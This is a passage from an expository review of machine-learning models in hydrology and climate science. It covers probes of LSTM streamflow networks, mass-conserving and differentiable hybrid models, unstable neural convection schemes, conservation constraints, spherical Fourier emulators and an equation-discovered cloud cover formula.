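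When the team fitted a separate probe for snow to all 669 catchments, every weight shrank to zero, because snow matters in very few of them. On the 33 catchments where more than 5 per cent of precipitation falls as snow, the median correlation was 0.84. The probe therefore explains about 71 per cent of the variation in snow, which is the square of the correlation, rather than the 84 per cent that Lees and colleagues infer. The value of one cell in the network barely changed in summer but rose and fell with the snow in winter.

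Two control experiments tested whether the soil result was specific to place and time. In one, the team fitted the probe to cell states from the wrong catchment, and in the other they shifted the data by 180 days.

| Soil depth | Correct catchment and day | Wrong catchment | Shifted 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
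| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The fall in the last column is convincing for the upper layers. The wrong-catchment column is less convincing, because a cell state from elsewhere in Britain still gave correlations of about 0.7. Lees and colleagues attribute this to soil moisture rising and falling together across the country. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that much of the headline correlation reflects Britain's shared weather and seasons.

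ERA5-Land is partly a model, and it doesn't use direct measurements of soil moisture. The team repeated the test with a satellite product and got a median correlation of 0.64. The two datasets had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so some of the drop probably comes from uncertainty about the true soil moisture.

### Present in the network, but is it used?

A successful probe shows that soil moisture can be recovered from the cell state. Lees and colleagues go further and conclude that the LSTM gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. They argue that training keeps only what helps predict flow, and that learning the real process is easier than learning separate coincidences for hundreds of catchments.

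That makes their conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it. Soil moisture depends largely on recent rain and evaporation, so almost any running summary of the weather will correlate with it. Hoedt and colleagues point out that training only the last layer of an LSTM with random weights is enough to make it useful for predicting time series. A probe of an untrained LSTM would therefore have been a stricter control than the two in the table, because it would show how much of the correlation comes from the network's design alone.

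An engineer could test directly whether the network uses its snow information by changing the cell state on a day in March, along the direction that the probe uses to estimate snow, and then running the network to May. If the network uses that direction as a snow store, adding snow should raise the spring flow and removing it should lower it, as in the snowmelt model with a running total. If the flow doesn't change, the network carries the information without using it in this way. Lees and colleagues did not intervene on the cell state. The more recent *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* still describes the match between such models' internal functioning and the real mechanisms of streamflow as largely underexplored.

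An experiment in California suggests that the distinction matters. Researchers trained LSTMs to predict both river flow and evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants actually give off. The predicted evapotranspiration closely matched a process model's, with an average NSE of 0.98, and rose as it should when the researchers raised the temperature. The networks had learned how warming affects evapotranspiration, but their predicted river flow did not fall to match.

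### River flow in a warmer climate

The California experiment mainly tested whether LSTMs respond sensibly to warming. It raised the recorded temperatures in 15 catchments by 1 to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. More water should then evaporate and less should reach the river over the year. All three process models predicted this in every catchment. The LSTM had been more accurate than any of them on past flows, but it predicted that total flow would rise in 6 of the 15 catchments.

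Training on more places helped. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States predicted similar increases in flow in only 27 of them, and some of those contain glaciers, whose melting could plausibly raise the flow for a while. Giving the Californian network evapotranspiration from SAC-SMA as an extra input removed all the unrealistic increases. Using evapotranspiration from either of the other two process models produced more unrealistic increases, so this remedy depends on having a good process model.

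Wi and Steinschneider then asked whether the size of the change was right as well as its direction. They trained three process models and three kinds of LSTM on catchments around the Great Lakes, and warmed the weather by 4 °C. They did everything twice, with two estimates of PET. The Hamon method relies on temperature and day length:

PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × D × e(T) / (T + 273.2)

D is the number of daylight hours and e(T) is the pressure of saturated water vapour, which rises steeply with temperature. Warming a day from 10 to 14 °C raises the Hamon estimate by about 28 per cent. The Priestley–Taylor estimate rises much less because it starts from the energy that reaches the ground, which warming alone hardly changes. The two methods give similar averages in today's climate, but at 4 °C of warming the Hamon estimate was about 16 per cent higher, and hydrologists generally consider it an overestimate.

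With Hamon PET, every model's median prediction was a fall in average flow of between 17 and 25 per cent. With Priestley–Taylor PET, the process models predicted a fall of only 6 to 9 per cent, while the ordinary LSTM still predicted 20 per cent. The LSTM trained across the United States, which doesn't take PET as an input, predicted a fall of about 25 per cent for catchments in the region. Training on more data made predicted increases in flow rarer but did not correct the size of the predicted decline.

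Wi and Steinschneider traced the likely cause to the training data. They compared pairs of US catchments that had nearly equal precipitation but differed in temperature by 4 °C. The warmer catchment had about 20 per cent less flow, but it also received about 9 per cent more sunlight, which increases evaporation too. Its potential evapotranspiration (PET) was about 20 per cent higher, whereas the same warming without extra sunlight would raise PET by about 11.5 per cent. If an LSTM learned from such differences, its response to temperature would include some of the effect of sunlight. This explanation is based only on behaviour and data, because nobody located the mistake in the network's weights or cell state.

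There are no observations of the Great Lakes at 4 °C warmer, so the process models serve as the benchmark. They are not an independent benchmark, because their equations tie evaporation to PET and must therefore predict smaller losses when PET is lower. The case against the LSTM therefore depends on the physics behind the energy-based estimate. That physics is well supported, but the finding that 20 per cent is too high deserves more confidence than the specific range of 6 to 9 per cent.

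### Making the network conserve water

One remedy is to turn the cells into real stores of water. Hoedt and colleagues designed a mass-conserving LSTM, or MC-LSTM, which treats precipitation differently from its other inputs:

- water before outflow: mₜ = Rₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜxₜ
- water kept: cₜ = (1 − oₜ) × mₜ
- water released: hₜ = oₜ × mₜ

Here xₜ is the day's precipitation in millimetres. The input gate i divides it among the cells in shares that add up to 1, and the matrix R moves water between cells without creating or destroying any. The other inputs, such as temperature, only control the gates.

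Suppose one cell holds 40 mm as snow and another holds 60 mm as soil water. On a mild day, 10 mm of rain falls on the soil and a tenth of the snow melts into it, leaving 36 mm of snow and 74 mm in the soil. If the output gate releases a tenth of the soil water, 7.4 mm leaves and 66.6 mm stays. The snow, the remaining soil water and the outflow add up to 110 mm, which equals the original 100 mm plus the rain.

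Water also evaporates, so the river version has a "trash cell" whose outflow the network excludes from the predicted river flow. The MC-LSTM was slightly less accurate overall than the ordinary LSTM, with a median NSE of 0.744 compared with 0.763. It underestimated the highest 2 per cent of flows by 14.7 per cent instead of 15.7, an improvement that was statistically significant but small for flood forecasting. In one catchment, the sum of four cells closely followed the snow in an established snow model, although the network had never received snow data.

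Conserving water did not fix the MC-LSTM's response to warming. In the Great Lakes test, its predictions barely depended on which PET estimate it received, and with the lower estimate it still lost more water than the process models did. The trash cell can take any amount of water, so the total balances even when the implied evaporation is unrealistic. On some days, the amount discarded was two to five times a satellite-based estimate of evapotranspiration.

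Because the trash cell has a known job, Wi and Steinschneider could see what was wrong with it and repair it. They capped its outflow at PET and sent any excess back to the river:

river flow = sum of the other cells' outflow + max(0, trash-cell outflow − PET)

With the cap, the network's losses under warming came close to those of the process models for both PET estimates. Its evapotranspiration also matched the satellite-based estimate about as well as the best process models, though it was never trained on evapotranspiration. On catchments held out of training, it still predicted river flow far more accurately than process models with settings borrowed from nearby catchments. The ordinary LSTM had the best NSE, though the capped network had the least overall bias. The cap assumes that water leaves a catchment only by river or evaporation, which is fair around the Great Lakes but poor where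 canals or deep groundwater carry much of it away.

### When the rainfall record is wrong

The hydrologist Keith Beven has argued that conservation may be a handicap when the data don't balance. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, of which 600 evaporates and 400 reaches the river, but its gauges miss a fifth and record only 800. A model that conserves water can match the river's flow only by wrongly cutting evaporation to 400. Its trash cell can absorb recorded rain that never fell, but the model has no way to add rain that the gauges missed. An ordinary LSTM can learn that this river carries more water than the gauge readings imply.

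Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this with two US weather datasets that disagree about long-term precipitation, especially in the east, so at least one must be biased. They ran SAC-SMA, an LSTM and an MC-LSTM on both. Enforcing conservation appeared to reduce overall skill, and the networks learned to account for biases that varied by place and time. However, this effect explained only a small part of the LSTM's advantage over SAC-SMA. An earlier study by much the same team, *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), found that both kinds of LSTM remained relatively accurate for extreme flows, but that the constraint also lowered skill for those flows.

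Beven is therefore right, but the effect is modest and matters mainly for forecasting. A learned correction for faulty gauges is useful while the gauges stay the same. If a planner feeds the network rainfall from a climate model, which has different biases, the network may correct for an error that is no longer there.

Most of the LSTM's advantage must come from something else. Lees and colleagues suggest that the unexplained part of the cell state may represent processes that most catchment models leave out, such as reservoir operations and water withdrawals. A probe can't discover these on its own because it can only test for a known quantity.

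### Letting a network set the parameters of a process model

Chaopeng Shen's group at Pennsylvania State University starts from the process model instead. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, used HBV, which moves water through stores of snow, soil water and groundwater. Modellers normally tune its parameters for each catchment. Here an LSTM sets them from the weather and the catchment's attributes, and HBV's equations then calculate the flow. Three of those equations, slightly simplified, are:

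- snowmelt = θ × (temperature − melting threshold)
- water available for runoff = (rain + meltwater) × (S / F)^β
- evapotranspiration = PET × (S / L)^γ

S is the water in the soil, F is the most the soil can hold, and L is the soil water level above which water no longer limits evapotranspiration. Neither ratio may exceed 1. The network supplies θ, β, γ, F and L. The first equation has the same form as the "2 mm per degree" rule, but HBV also tracks the remaining snow.

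Nobody knows the correct parameters, so the team could not train the network on them directly. They wrote HBV in software that calculates how a small change in any parameter alters the predicted flow. Training can then pass the error in the flow back through HBV's equations to the network's weights, which is why such models are called differentiable.

The hybrid reached a median NSE of 0.732 on 671 US catchments, compared with 0.748 for an LSTM with the same setup. With another weather dataset, the hybrid scored 0.715 and the LSTM 0.722. The hybrid also outputs snow, soil water, groundwater and evapotranspiration in physical units, without a probe. Feng and colleagues report that its estimates of evapotranspiration and of the share of streamflow from groundwater agreed fairly well with other estimates.

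The parameters are still partly opaque. In some versions the network changes β or γ every day. If the soil is half full, a quarter of the rain becomes runoff when β is 2 and half does when β is 1, so the network can double a day's runoff by changing one number. A user can see that β changed but not why. This flexibility may well matter for accuracy, because an earlier approach, in which a network only chose parameters for an existing process model, was much less accurate than pure LSTMs.

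The third equation is attractive to planners because it prevents evapotranspiration from exceeding PET, much like the cap that repaired the MC-LSTM. It doesn't guarantee a sensible answer in a warmer climate, because the network that sets the parameters also takes temperature as an input and could respond badly to values outside its training data. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, examined the use of these models for climate impacts and for rivers without gauges.

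Named stores also help with daily forecasting. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* compares using new observations to adjust a differentiable model's water stores with using them to adjust its weather inputs. If a survey finds 30 mm more snow than the model holds, a forecaster can add 30 mm to HBV's snowpack. To do the same in an ordinary LSTM, the forecaster would first have to know which cells represent snow and whether changing them would change the predicted streamflow.

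## Neural networks in climate and weather models whose failures were traced to a part

Climate modellers also put neural networks inside physics-based models, usually replacing one parametrization and keeping the other equations. A network that is accurate on stored data can still ruin the simulation, because its output changes the weather it receives as input at the next time step. Developers have traced failures in these networks, and in a weather emulator with no physical equations, to design choices.

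### Simulations that crashed within days

A typical climate model has grid cells 25 to 200 km wide, which is much too coarse to simulate convection, the rising air currents that produce storms. Models with a 4 km grid can simulate large storms but need too much computing time to simulate a century. Developers therefore run a fine-grid model for a short period and train a neural network on the results. For each column of air, the network takes in the temperature and humidity at every height and predicts how fast convection and other small-scale processes heat and moisten the air at each height.

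For *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a nine-layer network on a year of data from SPCAM, a climate model with a small storm model in every grid column. The network replaced the storm models and the radiation scheme, made that part of the calculation about 20 times faster, and ran stably for several simulated years.

Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, tested a network trained on 80 days of a simulated ocean-covered planet. Such networks could run stably in a single column of air with prescribed surrounding conditions. But when this one interacted with the winds of a three-dimensional model, the simulation crashed after six days.

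To find out why, they calculated the network's linear response, a matrix of the gradients of every output with respect to every input. The matrix showed that the network relied on a close correlation between rainfall and the state of the air above 10 km. Deep storms carry moisture up to that height, so humid air there is largely a result of rain. In the climate model, the network reversed this cause and effect, so moisture at the top of the column produced rain below.

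Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without upper-air temperature and humidity as inputs, and the simulations stopped crashing. The simulations' forecasts were more accurate than those of the same coarse model with no parametrization of small-scale processes, although the average state of the simulated atmosphere slowly drifted.

### A wave model of the crash

The reversed correlation explains why the network's response was wrong but not why the error grew until the simulation failed. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, suspected a feedback between the network and gravity waves, which are ripples that travel through the air as buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its original height. They combined the linear response with a simple model of these waves:

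- change in humidity = network's moistening − w × (rise in average humidity with height)
- change in heat content = network's heating − w × (rise in average heat content with height)
- change in w = effect of buoyancy − friction

Here w is the vertical wind. The network's moistening and heating come from the response matrix, so each depends on humidity and heat content at every level. For a given wavelength, the three equations reduce to a single matrix, and each eigenvalue λ of that matrix corresponds to one wave pattern. The wave's growth rate is the real part of λ, and its speed is −Im(λ)/k, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength.

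With all inputs present, one of the waves was 6,283 km long, travelled at 44 metres per second and had a growth rate of 1.29 a day, which means it grew about 3.6-fold each day. If that rate continued for six days, a disturbance of 0.01 °C would reach about 23 °C. The equations hold only for small disturbances, so this figure only illustrates how quickly a tiny error could become serious.

The team then set parts of the response matrix to zero, to see which inputs were responsible.

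| Upper-air inputs kept | Speed of the fastest growing wave pattern | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | No result given |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | No result given |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Did not crash |

Removing only one kind of input would therefore probably not have worked. Some waves still grew after the team removed both kinds, but they stayed almost in place, and the full simulation kept running. Brenowitz and colleagues concluded that growing waves are dangerous when they move faster than about 5 metres per second. They speculate that these waves push the simulation to the edge of the training data, where the network has to extrapolate and can predict unlimited heating. A random forest cannot predict unlimited heating, because its predictions are averages of training examples.

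A more ordinary check had found no problem with this network. The network predicted much more rain when the air a few kilometres up was moist, consistent with observations.

The second case, a harder test of the wave model, was a network trained on a version of SPCAM with 32 storm columns per grid cell instead of eight. It crashed every simulation within about two weeks, and with its upper-air inputs removed it still crashed after about three days. Its gradients were also very noisy. Even the stable SPCAM network seemed to produce waves faster than 300 metres per second until the team averaged its gradients over noisy inputs, as in the smooth gradient method.

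For the unstable network, the averaged gradients gave a usable prediction. With random changes to the input of about 1 per cent, the fastest-growing travelling waves in the wave model grew at a rate of about 1 a day. At 25 per cent the rate fell to about 0.001, with the sharpest improvement at about 16 per cent. The team then ran the climate model with the network's output averaged over 128 altered copies of each input. No simulation lasted more than 21 days with changes of 15 per cent or less, but some lasted longer at 20 per cent. This agreement is good evidence for the wave explanation, especially since the wave model leaves out the Earth's rotation and these crashes began outside the tropics. Brenowitz and colleagues don't recommend the averaging as a general remedy, because large random changes give the network inputs unlike its training data.

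### What removing an input explains

O'Loughlin and colleagues cite this work as an example of statistical understanding, because removing inputs does not change the network's own parts. That is right about the network but understates what the team learned about the climate model.

The network is one part of the climate model, just as the cloud microphysics scheme is one part of CESM2. Brenowitz and colleagues traced the crashes to the network, described how it amplifies waves in the surrounding equations, and linked a change in the network to the end of the crashes. This is component-level understanding of the climate model and most of a mechanistic explanation of the crashes.

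However, nobody found the layer or weights that connected upper-air moisture to rain, so the network's inner workings remained unexplained. This became a practical problem when the same repair failed on the SPCAM network. The team could describe the waves that network amplified, but could only guess that it amplified them because it fit the training data imperfectly.

### Selecting inputs with causal tests

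Brenowitz and Bretherton used knowledge of storms to decide which inputs to drop. Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, used a statistical procedure instead. They trained 65 networks on SPCAM data, one for each output, such as heating at a particular height, and used the procedure to select each network's inputs from up to 94 candidates.

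It works by asking whether an input still says anything about the output once other inputs are known. The test is the partial correlation between input X and output Y, given another input Z:

r(X,Y | Z) = [r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z)] / √[(1 − r(X,Z)²)(1 − r(Y,Z)²)]

Suppose upper-air humidity (X) has a correlation of 0.72 with rain (Y), and lower-air humidity (Z) has a correlation of 0.8 with X and 0.9 with Y. The numerator of the partial correlation between X and Y is then 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9, or zero. Upper-air humidity adds nothing once lower-air humidity is accounted for, so the procedure drops it. The procedure first discards inputs that have no correlation with the output, then tests each remaining input while controlling for the strongest of the others, then the two strongest, and so on. The team repeated this in all 8,192 grid columns and kept only the inputs that passed in a large enough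 share of them.

Treating the surviving inputs as causes requires some assumptions, chiefly that the data include every common cause. The test also covers only linear relationships, a restriction the team considers reasonable over a 30-minute time step.

With the selected inputs, the climate model ran stably and produced a climate close to that of the original SPCAM. The team also found that the networks with all 94 inputs had learned spurious correlations, which made the real physical drivers look less important than they were. An attribution map could therefore accurately show what such a network relies on and still mislead a scientist about what drives convection.

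The benefit for projections is less clear. *The key role of causal discovery to improve data-driven parameterizations*, a conference abstract by the same group (Iglesias-Suarez, Eyring and colleagues, 2023), reports that the causal version clearly outperformed the one with all inputs, but the full paper describes the two versions as similarly able to handle unseen climates. The selected inputs were much the same in colder and warmer climates, so choosing the right inputs does not seem to be enough. A network can still learn the wrong response to an input that is a real cause, as the streamflow networks did with temperature.

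### Budgets that did not balance

A stable simulation can still create energy or water out of nothing. Even small errors matter, because the extra carbon dioxide in a realistic projection changes the planet's energy balance by only a few watts per square metre. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, measured these errors in networks trained on three months of SPCAM data from an ocean-covered planet. Each network took in 304 numbers describing a column of air and produced 218. Four conservation laws, for energy, water, sunlight and the infrared radiation that the planet emits, connect these inputs and outputs.

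The team built the laws into one network by having it predict only 214 outputs. Fixed layers at the end calculate the other four. The arithmetic is that of any budget: if the total is 100 and two of the three terms are 60 and 25, the third must be 15. For sunlight, the rule is:

sunlight absorbed at the surface = net sunlight entering at the top − sunlight absorbed by the air

If 300 watts per square metre enter and the air absorbs 70, the surface must absorb 230. The network may get the air's absorption wrong, but the two absorbed amounts will always add up to the amount that enters. Training scores all 218 outputs, so an error in a calculated term also affects how training adjusts the network's weights.

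For comparison, the team trained other networks to minimise α × violation + (1 − α) × error, where α sets the weight of the penalty for breaking the laws. The team then tested every network on the climate it was trained on and on one with the sea surface 4 °C warmer.

| Network | Error, same climate | Violation, same climate | Error, 4 °C warmer | Violation, 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
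| Small penalty (α = 0.01) | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Equal penalty (α = 0.5) | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Laws built in | 169 | 0.0000000007 | 567 | 0.000000002 |

All the figures are mean squares. Taking square roots gives the unconstrained network a typical imbalance of about 21 watts per square metre in the climate it was trained on and about 550 in the warmer one. The second value is more than twice the sunlight that the Earth absorbs per square metre on average. Surpluses in some columns would partly cancel deficits in others, and a few extreme columns probably account for much of the total, but a climate model could not use such a network for long projections.

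O'Loughlin and colleagues write that the unconstrained network was the most accurate in the familiar climate, perhaps for the wrong reasons. In this experiment, however, the network with the small penalty was slightly more accurate. Their description does fit a follow-up with more data and tuning, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019), where the errors were 149 with no constraint, 151 with a small penalty and 152 with the laws built in. In both experiments, a developer who looked only at accuracy in the familiar climate would have had no reason to suspect the unconstrained network.

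### What building in the law adds

The network with the small penalty had the lowest error in the warmer climate, but its violation of the laws rose from 125 to 2,000 under warming, because the penalty acts only during training and only on the training data. The advantage of building the laws into the network is a guarantee rather than greater accuracy, since the fixed layers enforce the laws in any climate, to within rounding error.

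O'Loughlin and colleagues count the fixed layers as component-level understanding, because researchers know what these layers do and can attribute the balanced budget to them. They compare the penalty to correcting a climate model's output afterwards. Their argument works for the balanced budget but less well for the improvement under warming, because the penalty produced a larger improvement without any special layer. Something about exposure to the laws during training seems to help, but nobody has located its effect inside the network.

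A balanced budget can also contain wrong terms. Suppose the true terms are 60, 25 and 15, and the network predicts 50 and 20 for the first two. The fixed layer then returns 30 for the third. This keeps the total at 100 but adds both errors to the third term, making it twice what it should be. The mass-conserving streamflow network had much the same problem with its trash cell.

The follow-up study found this in the atmosphere. Its main network calculated the heating and moistening of the lowest layer of air from the budget. The team trained five versions that each calculated these terms at a different height, and each had unusually large errors at that height. This is strong evidence that calculating a layer's terms from the budget caused the large errors there. Doubling the weight of the calculated terms during training largely removed the excess error, though the total error rose.

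The same study also tested ordinary networks with the budget applied only after training. Their total error was within 3 per cent of that of networks trained with the budget built in, but the calculated terms were usually less accurate. In one pair of networks, the error in the calculated moistening term was 44 with the budget built in and about 240 when it was added later.

Both studies scored the networks on stored data and did not test whether a climate simulation would run well with them. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues also warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, for instance in the tropics of a warmer climate.

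### A weather emulator that treated the globe as flat

Forecasters can also replace the whole weather model with a network, which predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the next input. FourCastNet, an early network of this kind, used Fourier transforms, which rewrite a map as a sum of waves. In the simplest version, a layer multiplies each wave by a learned number and adds the waves up again, so distant places can affect one another in a single step. O'Loughlin and colleagues write that numerical instability limited FourCastNet to forecasts of less than ten days.

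Its developers suspected that the Fourier transform was the cause. On a grid of latitude and longitude, the transform treats the map as a flat tile that repeats in every direction. The map does repeat from east to west, but not from north to south. In the transform, a wave that leaves the top of the map at the North Pole re-enters at the bottom, at the South Pole. On a real globe, it would cross the pole and travel south on the other side. The grid also distorts distance. With points every quarter degree, neighbours on the equator are about 28 km apart, while those in the row next to the pole are about 120 metres apart.

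Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns that fit on a sphere. Each pattern has a degree l, which sets how fine it is, and an order m, which distinguishes patterns of the same degree. The new layer is:

new amount of pattern (l, m) = κ(l) × old amount of pattern (l, m)

Training sets one number κ for each degree. Rotating the globe only mixes patterns of the same degree, so rotating the weather before applying the layer gives the same result as rotating the layer's output. A flat Fourier layer has the same property for shifts. But as *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) points out, there is no consistent way to shift everything on a sphere, and rotations are the natural replacement. A separate learned map of positions lets the full network treat different places differently.

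Bonev and colleagues trained the emulator on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. It stayed stable for a simulated year, or 1,460 steps, compared with 25 days for a similar emulator with flat transforms. Simulating the year took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

Standard forecast scores would not have revealed the fault. The spherical emulator scored 0.873 and a flat one scored 0.868, where 1 is perfect, on five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a common test of large-scale weather patterns. A second spherical version, with the same number of parameters as the flat one, scored 0.860. The fault appeared only when the emulators ran for longer, as spurious patterns that grew towards the poles.

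O'Loughlin and colleagues regard this as a clear case of component-level understanding, and they doubt that attribution would have found the cause. The location of the errors supports their view, since a flat transform should do the most harm near the poles. But other parts of the design changed too. In a six-month comparison over Antarctica, an emulator with the older design broke down early and had faults everywhere. A flat emulator that shared many of the new design choices had milder faults, and the spherical one had none that were visible. The transform therefore explains the polar errors well, but some of the improvement over the older design must have come from the other changes.

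The developers could find this fault without examining a latent state because they had chosen the transform and knew what it assumed. The inputs to the convection networks and the fixed budget layers were also deliberate choices. Diagnosis is much harder when the fault lies in something the network learned. Stability is also a modest standard for a climate model. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) notes that several recent emulators run stably for long periods with small biases, but that it is unclear whether they have learned physical climate processes.

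### Training the network inside the physical model

Hybrid models, which run learned parts inside a physical core, avoid some of this uncertainty because known equations still calculate how the air moves. The convection networks were an early form, but their developers trained them on stored data and connected them to the core afterwards, so the training never included the feedback that caused the crashes. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues list proposed remedies that include training the network while it is coupled to the climate model. Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, takes this approach. Its physical core is differentiable, like the version of the HBV river model that Feng and colleagues built.

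Joint training could make later diagnosis harder. If the core moves heat towards the poles too slowly, the network can learn to compensate, and the forecast will look right. An engineer who then corrected the core would make the forecast worse, and might wrongly blame the correction. Lenhard and Winsberg described the same difficulty in physics-based models. A developer could check for such compensation by running the trained network with a different core, or by comparing the heating it predicts with a storm-resolving simulation.

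## Cloud and turbulence models expressed as equations or filters

Brenowitz and colleagues could describe the waves that made their simulations crash, but not what the convection network had learned about rain. Some researchers avoid this problem by replacing the network with a formula short enough to read. Others keep the network and translate its weights into terms physicists already use.

### How a computer finds an equation

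Equation discovery searches for both a formula and its constants, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the constants in a formula that a person has chosen. The idea is nearly as old as AI research, and *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) lists early programs such as BACON. Climate researchers use two versions of equation discovery.

In sparse regression, the researcher writes a library of candidate terms, and the computer looks for a weighted sum that fits the data using as few of them as possible. Suppose the library for the snowmelt example holds T, S, T², S² and TS. No weighted sum of these equals the smaller of 2T and S, so the search can only return an approximation, however much data it has. A bigger library can express more, but *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that it makes the search more complex and computationally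 demanding.

In symbolic regression, the researcher supplies operations, such as addition, division and exponentials, instead of finished terms. The computer generates random formulas, ranks them by accuracy and simplicity, and combines and alters the best ones over many rounds. If "the smaller of" is among the operations, this search could find the melt rule exactly.

Longer formulas nearly always fit the training data better, so the search returns the most accurate formula it found at each length. The researcher then decides how much extra error to accept for a shorter formula.

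### A formula for cloud cover with ten constants

A climate model has to estimate the share of each grid cell that clouds cover, because that affects how much sunlight reaches the ground. The standard scheme in ICON, a climate model developed mainly in Germany, relies almost entirely on relative humidity. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, searched for a better formula in two 40-day ICON simulations with a 2.5 km grid, starting in August 2016 and January 2020. They counted a fine grid cell as cloudy if it held more than a milligram of cloud water or ice per kilogram of air, then converted the results to the 80 km cells of a typical climate model.

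Symbolic regression copes badly with many inputs. The team therefore trained small neural networks first, adding one input at a time from 24 candidates and keeping whichever helped most. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and the rate at which humidity changes with height. Searches using these five inputs and others using fewer produced about 600 formulas. The team looked for one that was accurate, readable and consistent with most of seven physical requirements:

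- cloud cover stays between 0 and 100 per cent
- air without cloud water or ice has no cloud
- cover does not fall when humidity, cloud water or cloud ice rises (three requirements)
- cover does not rise with temperature
- the formula is smooth, without sudden jumps.

With its constants rounded, the chosen formula is:

f = 0.44 + 1.16h − 0.0145t + 2.03h² + 0.00066t²h + 0.2g²(g + 3) − 1/(0.86w + 3.25i + 1.06)

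Here h is relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, t is temperature minus its average of 257 K (−16 °C), and g is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height. Cloud water w and cloud ice i are in milligrams per kilogram of air. Cloud cover is f limited to the range 0 to 1, and it is set to zero if there is no cloud water or ice.

In the h and t terms, cloud increases with humidity and usually decreases with warmth. Because of the h² term, a small increase in humidity has the most effect in air that is already humid. The t²h term strengthens the effect of humidity at temperatures far from the average. The g term adds as much as 0.8 when humidity falls sharply with height, as at the top of marine stratocumulus, the thin sheets of low cloud that climate models tend to miss. The last term removes cloud where there is little water or ice. Ice counts almost four times as much as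 water, probably because ice clouds spread out more.

For air at average humidity and temperature, with 10 mg of cloud water and no humidity gradient, f is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34, or 34 per cent cover. Raising the humidity by 20 percentage points increases the cover to 65 per cent. If the humidity stays average but there is only 1 mg of cloud water, f is negative and the cell is clear.

In about 1 per cent of samples, the original formula predicted more cloud as dry air became drier. The team could find these conditions by setting the slope to zero, and they corrected the fault with a lower limit on humidity. Their most accurate neural network, which had 24 inputs, had a similar fault at humidities above 95 per cent, which they thought would be difficult to fix in the same way.

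The formula also breaks the temperature rule in places, which are easy to find because it is short. Its slope with respect to temperature is −0.0145 + 0.00132th. At 90 per cent humidity, the slope turns positive at about 21 °C, though cover rises by only about 2 percentage points between 21 and 31 °C. This may not be an error, since the simulated clouds did not always thin as the temperature rose.

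The formula explains 94 per cent of the variance in cloud cover in the simulations. Neural networks did better, as the root-mean-square errors show:

| Model | Inputs or terms | Typical error in cloud cover |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | up to 10 | 15.8 points |
| Best polynomial | up to 10 | 13.8 points |
| Chosen formula | 5 | 10.2 points |
| Neural network | 10 | 5.9 points |
| Neural network | 24 | 5.5 points |

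A network with only four inputs also slightly outperformed the formula, so the formula's larger error comes more from its mathematical form than from missing information. The formula does worst for thin, high cloud.

### New constants for new settings

Grundner and colleagues next applied their models to ERA5. Without retuning, every model explained less than 15 per cent of the variance, partly because ERA5 contains different amounts of cloud water and ice. After retuning on a single column of air at one moment, the formula had a typical error of 12.1 points, compared with 14.1 for the five-input network. With much more data, the network was again more accurate, with an error of 5.4 points compared with 7.8 for the formula. A short formula therefore has an advantage when observations are scarce, because it has few constants to adjust.

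Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* by using the formula inside a climate model, ICON. With its original constants, the formula produced far too much cloud. The team then tuned 24 constants, ten of them in the formula, until the model's global averages approached observations. The automatic tuning procedure ran 830 simulations, most only two days long.

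| Part of the formula | Fine-grid simulation | ERA5 | Tuned in ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | −0.0145 | similar | −0.0265 |
| h² | 2.03 | about 1.3 | 2.83 |
| t²h | 0.00066 | about 0.0003 | 0.00078 |
| g²(g + 3) | 0.20 | about 0.025 | 0.21 |
| w | 0.86 | about 0.14 | 0.68 |
| i | 3.25 | about 0.5 | 2.91 |

Some constants rose in one setting and fell in the other, so they can't all be fixed properties of clouds. Retuning also changed how the formula responds to temperature. After retuning, cloud cover at 90 per cent humidity starts to rise with temperature only at about 41 °C.

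For a fair comparison, the team tuned ICON with its standard cloud scheme in the same way and simulated 1979 to 1999 with both versions. The formula reduced the typical error in cloud cover from 11.7 to 9.9 points. The improvement was 76 per cent over the Southern Ocean and 50 per cent off Chile and Peru. Rainfall and temperature were about as accurate as before, but cloud increased over parts of Canada and Greenland, where the model already simulated too much.

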